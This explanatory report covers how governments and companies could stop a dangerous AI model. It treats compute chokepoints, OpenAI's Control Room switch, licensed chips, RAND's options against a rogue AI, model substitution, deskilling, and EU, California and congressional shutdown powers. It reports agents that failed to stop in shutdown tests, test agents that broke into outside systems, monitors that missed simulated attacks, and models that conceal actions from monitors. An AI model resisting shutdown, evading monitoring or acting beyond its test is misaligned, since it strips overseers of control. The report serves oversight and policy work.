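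Ownership of the chips is also concentrated. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71 percent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the computing power they use, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*. Anthropic rents mainly from Amazon and Google, and OpenAI from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave. If a developer refused to withdraw a dangerous model, the companies renting it the chips could cut off the developer's access.

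The biggest sites would be very hard to hide. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) puts the site Amazon runs for Anthropic at New Carlisle, Indiana, first in November 2026, with a capacity of about 1,037 megawatts (MW). SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 has about 946 MW and OpenAI's site at Abilene, Texas, about 824 MW. By comparison, the city of San Diego draws about 800 MW on average. Epoch AI finds these sites in satellite images and permit records, and often estimates their power from the cooling equipment visible outside.

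But its researchers concentrate on sites that will reach roughly 100 MW, and they warn that smaller ones are harder to find and add up to a lot of power. Owners outside the big five also hold 29 percent of the world's AI computing power, some of it in China, where Huawei makes its own AI chips. Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has 7 percent of the computing capacity of Colossus 2, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*.

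Seven percent is still a lot of computing power because the leading sites have grown so fast. Epoch AI found that the capacity of the largest single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. It projected that Colossus 2 would reach the equivalent of about 1.1 million H100s (a widely used Nvidia AI chip) in July 2026. Seven percent of that is 77,000, close to the 80,000 or so at the world's largest site in August 2024. A country that stayed out of an agreement to limit AI could therefore be far behind the leaders and still have a site about as large as any that existed two years earlier.

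### How much memory a model needs

Running a finished model takes much less hardware than training it. For a useful speed, the weights have to fit in a computer's working memory, and the amount they need is easy to calculate:

memory in bytes = number of parameters × bits per parameter ÷ 8

A parameter is one of the numbers that make up the weights. Developers can store each one in 8 bits (one byte) or round it to 4 bits, usually with some loss of quality.

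| Model | Memory at 8 bits | Memory at 4 bits |
|---|---|---|
| 1 trillion parameters | 1,000 GB | 500 GB |
| 27 billion parameters | 27 GB | 13.5 GB |

A common type of AI server contains eight H100 chips with 80 GB of memory each, or 640 GB in total. The trillion-parameter model fits on one of these servers at 4 bits and needs two at 8 bits. A server with eight of the newer H200 chips has 1,128 GB, enough for the 8-bit version. A laptop with 32 GB can hold the smaller model comfortably at 4 bits. At 8 bits the model would barely fit, leaving only 5 GB for the text being processed and all other programs. The larger model would need the memory of about 16 such laptops even at 4 bits.

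So computing power is a chokepoint for training a leading model and for offering one to millions of people, because both take thousands of chips. It is a much weaker chokepoint for running a single copy of a large model on an eight-chip server. Such a server costs a few hundred thousand dollars and draws about 10 kilowatts. New Carlisle could power roughly 100,000 of them, and a site with several thousand would still be below the 100 MW that Epoch AI looks for. A well-funded criminal group could keep one in an ordinary building.

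A 27-billion-parameter model can run on an ordinary laptop, so it has no hardware chokepoint unless laptops themselves are controlled. Qwen 3.8 27B, the model that most often failed to stop in the *ShutdownMod* tests, is this size. Hardware controls also miss increasingly capable models, because models small enough for a home computer have been catching up with the previous year's leading models.

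Controlling chips would still limit how many copies of a model run at once. This would help against harms that grow with the number of copies, such as fraud against millions of people or a search for flaws in thousands of programs. It would help much less when the harm needs only one good answer, such as instructions for making a pathogen, because a slow copy on one server could provide it.

### Stopping one company's own work

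The narrowest kind of emergency stop covers the work of a single company. In November 2026 OpenAI announced Control Room, a central system that can halt the jobs its researchers run, such as training experiments and tests of new models. ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Develops AI Kill Switch For Rogue Models* (2026) describes how it works:

1. A new job registers with Control Room and receives an ID, which links it to an approved safety case (an argument that the work is safe enough to do).
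2. Whenever the job needs output from a model, it sends the ID to the inference engine, the system that runs the model.
3. The engine checks with Control Room that the job still has permission, and only then produces the output.
4. If a person or a monitoring system has stopped the job, the engine refuses the request.

The job's own code may keep running, but it gets nothing more from the model. Unlike the agents in *ShutdownMod*, the model doesn't have to cooperate. According to *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026), the engines refuse every request if Control Room itself breaks down.

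OpenAI says a stop takes at most 35 seconds. The delay arises because the system briefly stores recent permissions to cope with the volume of requests, and the company hopes to reduce it to zero. But CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* points out that the 35 seconds begin only when Control Room receives the order. Under OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), staff must pause suspicious activity unless they can clear it as a false alarm within 30 minutes. A response could therefore take more than half an hour after the first alert, with the switch accounting for about 2 percent of that time.

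A monitoring system may also fail to raise an alert. Axios reported that Anthropic tested its own monitoring on 40 simulated attacks, running each ten times. The monitoring missed half of them every time and reliably caught only eight. The attacks were designed for the test, so the rates may not apply to ordinary misbehaviour, but they suggest that detection limits a company's response much more than how quickly it can switch a model off. In 2026, AI agents under test reached outside systems, so stopping a model at its source may not end all the effects of its actions.

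OpenAI has published no independent tests of Control Room and no figures on how often staff have used it. Control Room also covers only research. The models the public uses run on separate, more centralised infrastructure with its own tools for taking a model down, so the 35-second figure is not an estimate of how quickly OpenAI could withdraw ChatGPT.

### Chips that need a licence

A government could stop chips owned by many companies if each chip needed permission to work. *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), a report by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, proposes this for the specialised AI chips used in data centres. A security module on each chip would check for an up-to-date licence from the manufacturer or a regulator, and would block the chip if it found none. Some commercial hardware already works this way, and AI chips already have many of the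 necessary parts. CNAS estimated that leading companies could make the design secure enough in 18 months to four years.

A chip that needs a renewable licence stops when the licence expires, without anyone sending it a signal. If licences last 30 days and expire on staggered dates, half the chips stop within 15 days of a decision to end renewals, and the rest within 30. One-day licences would be much faster, but then a day-long fault at the licensing office could stop every chip. OpenAI faced the same trade-off on a smaller scale with the stored permissions in Control Room, which are in effect 35-second licences.

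Ending a chip's licence is a clumsy way to withdraw one model, because a licensed chip can run any model. It is more useful for withdrawing a whole class of models. CNAS also describes chips that could prove how much computation a training run used without revealing the owner's data. A regulator could then refuse licences to companies that exceeded an agreed limit or would not take part in the checks.

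CNAS thinks only a small number of governments would have to agree on the design, because a few allied countries dominate the supply chain. Chips made before the change would lack the licence, though a firmware update could add an early version to some of them. This gap would shrink over time because old chips break or become too slow to be worth their electricity, and their owners can't make more. In this respect, they are much more like the refrigerant in old fridges than like copied weights. Huawei's chips would be a more lasting gap unless China joins.

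The owner of a chip can also attack it with tools, in private, for as long as it takes. CNAS accepts that existing commercial chips are not designed to resist such attacks, and recommends tracking who owns the chips and inspecting some of them. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) argues that the protection may have to withstand attackers with a state's resources. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) proposes putting thousands of small security blocks across each chip, each checking the authorisation separately, so that defeating one would not unlock the chip. The design is for future chips, and its security will remain uncertain until people have made such chips and tried to break them.

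### Measures against an AI that has already spread

Licensed chips would do little against an AI already running without permission on machines around the world. *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025), written for RAND, an American research organisation, examines three measures that the United States might take quickly and alone in this situation. It assumes that the AI is outside human control and threatens people on a catastrophic scale.

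One emergency stop would be to explode nuclear weapons in space, so that the electromagnetic pulse damages electronics on the ground. A single explosion produces a strong pulse over only about 100,000 square kilometres, so covering a tenth of the earth's roughly 150 million square kilometres of land would take about 150 explosions. Even then the pulse might not reach the right machines, because metal and concrete walls weaken it and large data centres may be particularly well shielded. The pulse would probably also badly damage power grids, which people would need to fight the AI, and other nuclear powers could mistake the explosions for the start of a war.

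Another option is to shut down the internet. The domain name system translates website names into numerical addresses, and nine of the 12 organisations that run its root servers have their headquarters in the United States, which gives that country some advantage. If all the root servers stopped, most lookups would probably fail after a day, but an AI could store the numerical addresses and use them directly. Physically disconnecting the network would be harder still, because it has more than 1,000 exchange points and about 600 active or planned undersea cables. Disabling the 10 to 20 largest exchange points and some important groups of cables would probably disrupt most traffic, but slower routes would remain. A shutdown would also only contain the AI, and people would then have to find and delete the copies without using the internet.

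The last option is to release other AI programs that spread from machine to machine and either delete the rogue AI or use up its computing power. Vermeer thinks these programs are more likely to work than the other options, but they are speculative, and one powerful enough to defeat the rogue AI might itself escape control.

He concludes that existing technical tools are unlikely to provide a reliable solution, so governments should plan together before a crisis, and preventing one is all the more important. This conclusion applies to an AI that has already spread. He deliberately left out more local measures, such as cutting the power to data centres. If authorities knew where the AI was running, he suggests, they would do better to cut the power to those sites or to the region than to use a nuclear pulse. The AI's memory requirements also offer some reassurance. An AI with a trillion parameters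 could store pieces of itself on many ordinary computers, but the machines able to run it at a useful speed are far fewer than those a typical computer virus can infect.

### What else a shutdown stops

Grounding the 737 MAX left every other type of aircraft flying, but cutting the power to a data centre can shut down more than the AI model. The same building may hold a bank's payment systems and a hospital's patient records, which would also go offline unless their owners had backups elsewhere.

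Sites full of AI chips also have many users. Epoch AI lists SpaceXAI, Anthropic and the programming-tool maker Cursor as users of Colossus 2. Switching off the whole site to stop SpaceXAI's Grok would also remove some of the computing power behind Anthropic's Claude. The large owners use their chips for search, advertising and thousands of cloud customers as well as for their own AI models. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used only 10 to 15 percent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, and that all the leading developers together probably used less than half. A general shutdown of AI chips would therefore interrupt a great deal of work unrelated to the most advanced models.

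This raises C in the rule p × H > C. Suppose that a model would do $500 million of damage if it is dangerous, and that removing it would cost its users $10 million. Removal is worthwhile if the chance of danger is above 10/500, or 2 percent. If the only way to stop the model is to cut the power to a site whose other work is worth $90 million over the same period, the cost rises to $100 million and the threshold to 20 percent. With a 10 percent chance of danger, officials should remove the model but leave the power on. (These numbers are invented.)

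So the best way to stop a hosted model is to use the provider's own switch, and cutting the power is a last resort for when the provider can't or won't act. Officials could reduce the collateral damage by finding out in advance which essential services share a site with advanced AI and making sure those services can move to another site.

### Attacks on the switch itself

A system that can stop chips remotely is an attractive target because an enemy who took it over could shut down hospitals and banks, or keep a dangerous model running after officials had ordered it to stop. The Washington Examiner's *An ‘AI kill switch’ won’t stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026), an opinion piece about a bill in Congress, expresses fear of such switches in its headline. Vermeer raises the problem for one of his own options, noting that a rogue AI might find and exploit a kill switch built into the programs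 sent to fight it.

Remote stops already exist. Cloud companies can switch off their customers' servers, and Anthropic switched off Fable 5. But today an attacker would have to break into each company separately to use these stops, whereas a single licensing office for every AI chip would put the power to shut them all down in one place.

The better reply is to divide the power. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* notes that chips could require authorisation from several parties. Suppose that attackers have a 5 percent chance each year of taking over any one licensing body, independently of the others. With a single body, they have a 5 percent chance of being able to issue false licences and to block real ones. If there are five bodies and any three can issue a licence, the attackers need to control three of them to do either, and the chance falls to about 0.1 percent. Requiring all five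 to agree would make false licences almost impossible, but then any one captured body could block a real licence, and the chance of that is 23 percent. (These figures are also invented, and a flaw in software that all five bodies used would make them far too optimistic.)

Some critics also worry that the switch would provide a back door for spying. CNAS replies that a licence does not require secret monitoring of users, and cites the security module in Apple's iPhones, which protects the owner's privacy while blocking unauthorised software (CNAS, 2024). But in the 1990s the US government promoted the Clipper chip, which encrypted telephone calls while letting officials obtain the keys. A researcher soon found a way to bypass the official access.

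Designers must also decide what happens when the licensing system fails. Control Room's rule of refusing every request in that case suits a research laboratory that can lose an afternoon's work, but it would be dangerous for chips that a hospital relies on. Long licences would partly solve this problem. If licences last 30 days and officials repair the system in two, only about 7 percent of the chips need renewal during the failure, and early renewal could protect those as well. However, a real order to stop could also take up to 30 days to reach every chip.

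## When the replacement is another AI system

After officials withdraw an AI model, most of its users will want to give the same work to another model, which may have the same fault. Replacing a harmful product with one that turns out to have the same or a similar fault is called regrettable substitution, and it has already happened with drugs and chemicals.

### Bextra, BPS and HFCs

When Merck withdrew Vioxx in September 2004, patients could switch to Bextra, a related drug made by Pfizer. Just over six months later, the FDA asked Pfizer to withdraw Bextra too. It had raised the risk of heart problems in short trials on bypass surgery patients, and nobody had adequate data on its long-term use. American Medical News (2005) noted that Vioxx had carried the same kind of risk. Doctors had also reported severe, sometimes fatal, skin reactions to Bextra and could not predict which patients would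 have them. Patients who switched to Bextra to protect their hearts therefore still faced a similar heart risk, as well as a new risk of severe skin reactions.

Bisphenol A (BPA) is a chemical used in hard plastics and till receipts, and it can mimic the hormone oestrogen. When customers began to avoid it, many manufacturers switched to a similar chemical, bisphenol S (BPS). Laboratory studies later found that BPS also mimics oestrogen, in many tests about as strongly as BPA. Manufacturers had chosen BPS because its similarity to BPA made it work much the same way in their products, but that similarity also made it likely to act like BPA in the body.

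Hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs) replaced CFCs in refrigerators and air conditioners. They contain no chlorine, so they spare the ozone layer, but the most common one warms the climate more than 1,000 times as much as the same weight of carbon dioxide. The switch was still an improvement, because CFCs were even worse for the climate. But the world was buying more air conditioners every year, and in 2016 governments agreed to phase HFCs down as well.

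### Do AI models make the same mistakes?

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the wrong answers of hundreds of models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, answered by 71 models, two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time on average. If they had picked wrong answers at random, they would have agreed a third of the time. On another set, with 349 models and more possible answers per question, they agreed 42 percent of the time, compared with 13 percent at random. The errors of 20 models that rated job applicants were also correlated.

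Agreement was higher between models that came from the same company, had the same basic design or were similar in size. It was also higher between more accurate models, even when they came from different companies and had different designs. This makes it harder to choose a replacement, because the models accurate enough to take over the work are also the most likely to repeat the original's mistakes.

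Kim and colleagues also had some models grade others. The graders scored weaker models too highly because they marked a wrong answer as correct whenever they would have given it themselves. An agency that used one AI model to check another could likewise miss the faults they shared.

Some of this agreement may come from the questions, since a plausible wrong answer can mislead almost anyone. Tieman and Markou (2026) allowed for this in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* by estimating how likely other models were to choose each wrong answer. They then measured how much more often two models failed together than chance would predict, across 38 recent models and ten tests.

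The researchers used file compression to judge how different two models were. A compression program saves space by finding repeated patterns, so if it saves a lot of extra space when it compresses two models' writing together, the models write in similar patterns. After a correction for how often each model used particular characters, the most similar pairs scored 0.167 for failing together and the most different pairs scored 0.086, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is the maximum. When the researchers compared the meaning of the models' answers instead, the pairs that differed most failed together about as often as the pairs that differed least.

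Choosing a very different model might therefore remove about half of the excess shared failure, though Tieman and Markou have not tested whether organisations that choose this way do better. Running more copies of one model helps little. In *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026), ten copies of the same model had the forecasting power of about 1.4 independent forecasters.

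In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) had GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro forecast the answers to 568 yes-or-no questions. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 that Spiro cites for people, but the method inflates the models' figure. Spiro subtracted the outcome (1 for yes, 0 for no) from each forecast, so all three errors on a question contain the same outcome. Three forecasters who said roughly 50 percent to every question, with small random differences, would have almost perfectly correlated errors without sharing any bias. A fair comparison with people would need their errors on the same questions, measured in the same way.

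If two models make the same mistakes on exams, that is only indirect evidence that they share dangerous faults. Both could get a chemistry question wrong even though only one of them would help someone make a weapon.

### Traits that pass through training data

A replacement can also inherit a fault from the model it replaces, because developers often train new models on the output of old ones. Alex Cloud and colleagues published an experiment on this in 2025, which Nief, Fu and colleagues describe and repeat in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026). The researchers told a "teacher" model that it loved a certain animal, such as cats, and had it continue lists of numbers. They discarded any answer that contained more than numbers and trained a "student" model on the rest. When asked for its favourite animal, the student named cats more often than before training.

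The trait passed when teacher and student came from the same base model, the trained model that developers adapt for particular uses. Cloud and colleagues did not find the effect between models that had started from different weights. Their mathematical explanation is that, under certain conditions, training on a teacher's output moves a student that started from the same weights towards the teacher, whatever the output is about. Researchers have begun to study whether harmful behaviour can pass in the same way as a harmless preference for cats.

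Nief and colleagues think the effect is fragile. They found it only with LoRA, which saves computing resources by training a small add-on instead of the model's own weights. The effect disappeared when they trained all the weights. It also depended on the wording around the question. When the test began with the same standing instruction as the training, one student model mentioned wolves in 50 percent of its answers, up from 9 percent before training. Without that instruction, the figure was only 13 percent.

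Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, dispute this. They got the effect when training all the weights of a small model. They also got it between models with different starting weights, training data, sizes and designs, though it was much weaker. When teacher and student came from the same small model, 97 percent of students showed a stronger preference than any student trained on numbers from an unbiased teacher, typically by 35 percentage points. When teacher and student differed in both starting weights and the order of their training data, 19 percent did, typically by less than one point. Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, also found that transfer was weaker and less reliable between different models.

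Tang and colleagues found more consistent transfer when the student was trained on the teacher's probabilities for each possible next word. A preference for bears then passed from teacher to student in 26 of 30 pairings of different models. A company has these probabilities for its own models, whereas a rival that copies answers over the internet usually gets only the text. So a company's next model is probably more likely to inherit traits this way than a competitor's. A competitor's model isn't necessarily independent, though, since some laboratories have trained their models on Claude's answers.

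OpenAI's models have already passed a harmless fault from one version to the next. From GPT-5.1 onwards, they mentioned goblins and gremlins more and more often, according to OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026). The company traced the habit to a "Nerdy" personality option, whose training had rewarded answers that mentioned such creatures. Engadget's *ChatGPT developed a goblin obsession after OpenAI tried to make it nerdy* quotes OpenAI's explanation that later training can spread a rewarded habit, especially when developers reuse the model's output as training data. OpenAI had started training GPT-5.5 before it found the cause, and GPT-5.5 had the habit too. The goblins were easy to notice once they appeared often enough, but a habit of giving slightly wrong medical advice could pass through several models before anyone noticed it.

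### What a shared flaw does to the calculation

Let q be the probability that the replacement has the same flaw, if the original has it. Replacing the original then removes only part of the expected harm:

harm removed = p × H × (1 − q)

Switching is worthwhile when this exceeds the cost C. Suppose that a model has a 20 percent chance of a flaw that would do $500 million of damage a year, so that p × H is $100 million, and that switching to another model costs its users $50 million a year. (These numbers are invented.)

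| | q = 0.1 | q = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Expected harm from the original | $100 million | $100 million |
| Harm that the switch removes | $90 million | $40 million |
| Cost of switching | $50 million | $50 million |
| Net result | $40 million gain | $10 million loss |
| Lowest p at which switching is worthwhile | 11% | 25% |

The evidence against the original is the same in both columns, but the officials should replace it only if q is below 0.5, the break-even point here. The formula also assumes that the replacement has no new faults. If it does have some, as Bextra did with its skin reactions, officials should also subtract the expected harm from those.

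The best way to estimate q, the chance that the replacement has a particular flaw, is to test the replacement for that flaw, as Anthropic did when it tried the Fable 5 jailbreak's results on other models. The studies of shared errors don't measure q. The 60 percent that Kim and colleagues found is the chance that two models agree when both are already wrong.

Even an imperfect test can change the decision. Suppose q is 0.6 and a test detects the flaw in 80 percent of the models that have it and never flags a model without it. Out of 100 possible replacements, 60 have the flaw, and 12 of those pass. The 40 without the flaw pass too. A replacement that passes then has a 12 in 52, or 23 percent, chance of having the flaw, and switching to it removes $77 million of expected harm, which turns the switch from a loss into a clear gain. But this works only for a flaw that people can describe well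 enough to test for. If officials suspect that a model behaves well in tests and badly elsewhere, passing the test is much weaker evidence that the replacement lacks the flaw.

### Why removing every model costs so much more

Withdrawing one AI model causes little disruption when users can switch to a competitor's. The Pentagon, for example, could move its work from Claude to ChatGPT and Grok, despite delays. Withdrawing the whole class of models would remove those competitors too, so the disruption would depend on what people could do without any of them.

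Suppose that the model in the example is worth $1 billion a year to its users and that a rival can do 95 percent of the job. Losing the model then costs them $50 million, as before. If officials withdraw every comparable model, the cost depends on how much of the job older models and people can do. (This counts only the first model's users, and the harm H is still $500 million.)

| Share of the job that older models and people can do | Cost of a class withdrawal | Lowest p at which it is worthwhile |
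|---|---|---|
| 90% | $100 million | 20% |
| 60% | $400 million | 80% |
| 0% | $1 billion | Never |

In the last row, users lose more than the flaw would cost, even if the flaw is certain to exist. That can change if H is large enough, and people who want a class withdrawal usually have in mind harms far greater than $500 million.

The more alike two AI models are, the more easily one can replace the other, but the more likely they are to share a flaw. Officials could then find that withdrawing one model causes little disruption but achieves little, and that withdrawing the whole class would work but be too disruptive.

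The FDA faced a mild version of this problem in 2005. It withdrew Bextra partly because the drug had no demonstrated advantage over similar painkillers, so patients would lose little. But trials had also linked Celebrex to heart problems, and the data suggested that the 18 other anti-inflammatory drugs on the FDA's list might raise the risk as well. Withdrawing all of them would have left arthritis patients without even ibuprofen. The FDA kept Celebrex on the market and asked for a boxed warning, its strongest kind, on all the prescription drugs in the group. The European Medicines Agency also agreed with Pfizer to suspend Bextra while still reviewing the drug's whole chemical family.

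A warning label is a poor substitute for withdrawal when the danger falls on people other than the user. An arthritis patient can weigh a drug's risk to their own heart, but the victims of a cyberattack have no say in which model the attacker used.

### Falling back on older models

If officials withdraw only models above a certain level of capability, people can go back to older ones, as Anthropic's customers did in June 2026 when they used Opus 4.8 in place of Fable 5. An older model is a good choice when the danger comes from a new ability, such as finding software flaws that earlier models miss. It is much less useful when the fault comes from data or training methods that developers have used for years. To avoid the goblins, for example, a user would have had to go back to a model older than GPT-5.1.

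An older model may also make different mistakes from the newest ones, since Kim and colleagues found less agreement between less accurate models. But it will usually make more mistakes, and work that people designed around a newer model may be too hard for it. The provider must also still be able to run the older model, which requires both the saved weights, which Anthropic has promised to keep, and enough chips to serve thousands of customers moving back at once.

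### Doctors after AI

People could also take the work back, if they can still do it. The best-known evidence that this ability can fade comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to look for growths in the bowel. Doctors remove growths called adenomas because they can turn into cancer. AI software can mark possible growths on screen during the examination.

In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced such software in late 2021. The centres were taking part in a trial that switched the AI on for some days and off for others. The researchers compared only the examinations done without AI, from the three months before the software arrived and the three months after. The 19 doctors were experienced, each having performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

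Before they started using AI, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4 percent of 795 patients. Afterwards, on days without AI, they found at least one in 22.4 percent of 648 patients. The rate fell by 6.0 percentage points (95 percent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5), and the fall remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex.

The study doesn't prove that AI caused the fall, as it had no comparison group of centres that never introduced the software. Poland also suspended its bowel cancer screening programme on 1 January 2022, which let the centres see more patients from their waiting lists. They did nearly twice as many examinations in the second period, so the patients may have differed in ways the researchers could not measure, and busier doctors may have looked less carefully. The largest falls came at the two centres that had started with the highest rates,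 which could partly reflect unusually good results in the first period. The average number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, hardly changed.

Even if AI did cause the fall, the doctors may not have lost any skill. Budzyń and colleagues suggest they may have become less motivated and focused when working without the AI. In that case, their performance might recover quickly if the software were permanently withdrawn, because they would stop expecting help. Three months is also too short to show what happens after ten years. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial on a different colonoscopy study, takes the opposite view and calls that study's results reassuring. The Polish result is a good reason to run a proper trial, but it is too weak to estimate how much skill people in other jobs will lose.

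### Keeping the skill by practice

People can keep their skills by continuing to use them. Airline pilots let the autopilot do most of the flying, but they still practise flying by hand and take regular tests in simulators. In 2013 the FAA urged airlines to give pilots more chances to fly by hand on ordinary flights, after an analysis of flight data found an increase in manual-handling errors. A hospital could have its doctors work without AI on certain days, and a software company could ask its programmers to fix some bugs without it.

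The Polish doctors had been doing something like this. They did 47 percent of their colonoscopies without AI in the second period, yet their detection rate on those examinations fell. If AI was responsible, practice alone was not enough to maintain their skill. Pilots also have an examiner who tells them when they are getting worse, and that may matter as much as the hours of practice. A hospital could track each doctor's detection rate on the days without AI and tell them if it falls.

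Practice preserves only the skills people already have, so a programmer who has always worked with AI would first have to learn to work without it. Practice also doesn't increase the number of people available. If ten radiologists with AI read as many scans as 30 could without it, a hospital that employs ten would fall far behind after a class withdrawal, however skilled they were. The hospital could pay for 20 more radiologists as insurance, but it would then give up most of the savings that led it to adopt AI.

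## Legal powers to order a shutdown: the European Union, California and Congress

If officials decided that removing an AI model would do more good than harm, they would need a legal power to order it. The European Union already has one. California and the US Congress are considering their own, after AI agents being tested attacked outside companies in the summer of 2026.

| | EU AI Act, Article 93 | California's proposal | AI Kill Switch Act |
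|---|---|---|---|
| Status | Law, usable since August 2026 | Recommendation to legislators | Bill in a House committee |
| Who may order removal | European Commission | State officials | US homeland security secretary |
| On what evidence | Removal is "necessary and appropriate" | Strong evidence of imminent catastrophe or a serious risk of losing control | An incident on the bill's list has already occurred |
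| What they can remove | A provider's general-purpose model, from the EU market | A dangerous model, or part of its operation | One company's system, or some users' access to it |
| How fast | Normally after the provider has had ten working days to respond | Immediately | No fixed deadline |
| Appeal | EU courts | Courts, which can suspend the order | The secretary, then a federal appeals court |

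### The European Union

Article 3 of the EU's AI Act defines "withdrawal" as any measure to stop an AI system in the supply chain from reaching the market, and "recall" as any measure to return a system to its provider, take it out of service or disable its use. Switching off a hosted model is both a withdrawal and a recall, whereas deleting an open-weight model's download page is only a withdrawal.

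Article 93 extends these measures to general-purpose models. The European Commission may request that a provider meet its legal duties, reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It can request risk reduction only if an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern" about a systemic risk, which roughly means large-scale harm to health, safety, rights or society. The clause on withdrawal requires only that the measure be necessary and appropriate, a condition that applies to all three kinds of request. On a literal reading, the Commission therefore needs less evidence to request withdrawal, the stronger measure, though EU courts would probably require the withdrawal to be proportionate.

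A provider that ignores a request from the Commission risks a fine of up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Before making a request, the Commission can open a "structured dialogue" with the provider and, if the provider offers to fix the problem, make that offer binding. Anthropic and the US government did something similar in June 2026, but without a written procedure in place.

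As far as is publicly known, the Commission has not yet used Article 93 to remove a model. The power covers only the EU market, so if the Commission had a model withdrawn, Americans could still use it, and many Europeans could reach it through a VPN, as Italians did with ChatGPT in 2023. Such a withdrawal would be acceptable if the danger were bad medical advice to Europeans, but it would do little to protect them from cyberattacks launched outside the EU.

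### California

In 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a bill that would have made the largest AI developers build a kill switch. He changed his position after attacks in the summer of 2026, and that September he ordered state agencies to recommend how to require one, according to CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). The agencies published their report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, in November. Newsom's announcement, in Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026), names four outside experts who advised on the report.

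A California proposal would let state officials immediately halt a model if they had "compelling evidence" of an imminent catastrophic threat or a serious risk of losing human control, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*. The order would stay in force while a court reviewed it, unless the developer won a temporary injunction. Officials would have to use the least restrictive measure that removed the threat, and lift the order once the immediate danger had passed. The state's emergency services office would then investigate what happened and update its safety guidance.

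Al Bayan, a newspaper in the United Arab Emirates, reports that the state would step in only if the developer could not or would not contain the problem, and that a complete shutdown would be a last resort. Developers would have to prepare containment plans with their cloud providers, covering how to stop training, disable agents and restrict access. Independent testers would regularly check that these plans worked and that a model could not resist shutdown or copy parts of itself to other servers.

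The report acknowledges that models already running on independent outside servers are hard to disable. The least-restrictive-measure rule can't help with these models, because it works only when someone controls the model and can choose between stronger and weaker steps. The proposal is therefore mainly a power over hosted models. That power is still broad, because OpenAI and Anthropic are both headquartered in California and either could apply a state order to its users worldwide.

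The word "catastrophic" would also exclude many dangerous products. California law currently defines a catastrophic risk as a single event that could kill more than 50 people or cause $1 billion in theft or damage, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. If the new power used that definition, it would not cover a product like Vioxx, which harmed its users one at a time.

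Officials would need evidence quickly, so the report proposes cutting the deadline for reporting critical incidents from 15 days to 48 hours, and to 24 hours when a catastrophe is imminent. Licensed auditors would test the models and give regulators their full findings, but they may hesitate to report bad news about a client. Rif Saurous, who works for the testing organisation METR, told a state senate hearing that auditors are under "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with AI companies. The report suggests that the state might assign auditors to companies, which would reduce that pressure.

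California's proposals for shutdown powers are not law. Legislators cannot introduce bills until they return on 7 December 2026, and Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to work with them on "real shutdown authority". A proposed ballot initiative would instead let a new commission issue emergency orders against imminent catastrophic harm, according to the Legislative Analyst's Office's *All Initiatives*.

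### The AI Kill Switch Act

The most detailed proposal in Congress is the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), which Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced in the House on 23 July. It covers an AI system only if developing it took more than $100 million of computing power and the company offers it to others and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year.

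The bill would require each company to be able to stop the system from producing output, cut off some or all of its users, and shut it down completely. When writing the detailed rules, the homeland security secretary would have to consider milder steps, such as slowing the system, disabling one ability, or moving essential work to a backup or an earlier version. The bill calls this a "graduated deployment-corrections framework", which closely resembles the range of measures O'Brien and colleagues proposed in 2023.

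The secretary could order a shutdown only after determining that a "covered incident" had occurred outside structured testing. The bill lists four kinds:

- The system sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down.
- It does something its developer or operator did not intend, and this kills at least ten people or causes at least $100 million of damage.
- It conceals an ability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
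- It pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, for example by switching off its own safety restrictions.

If officials thought there was a 30 percent chance that a model would do $10 billion of damage next week, the expected harm would be $3 billion. They still couldn't act under this bill if nothing on the list had happened yet, though they could under California's proposal. This bill would probably not have authorised the June order against Claude Fable 5 either, since researchers had found a jailbreak but nobody had reported any damage from it.

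In other ways the list is very broad. The last item has no minimum level of harm, so a coding assistant that reorganised files without being asked might qualify. The secretary's response would have to be proportionate, which should rule out a shutdown in a case like that, but the secretary would be the first to judge what was proportionate.

Lieu and Moran introduced the bill two days after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, but the bill might not cover that attack. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the bill excludes incidents in structured testing and covers only systems that a company offers to others, while the attack began inside a test and involved a model OpenAI had not released. A government lawyer could argue that a test is no longer structured once the agents have left it, but the bill still would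 not cover an unreleased model. Congress could close both gaps by adding incidents that begin in a test and affect outsiders.

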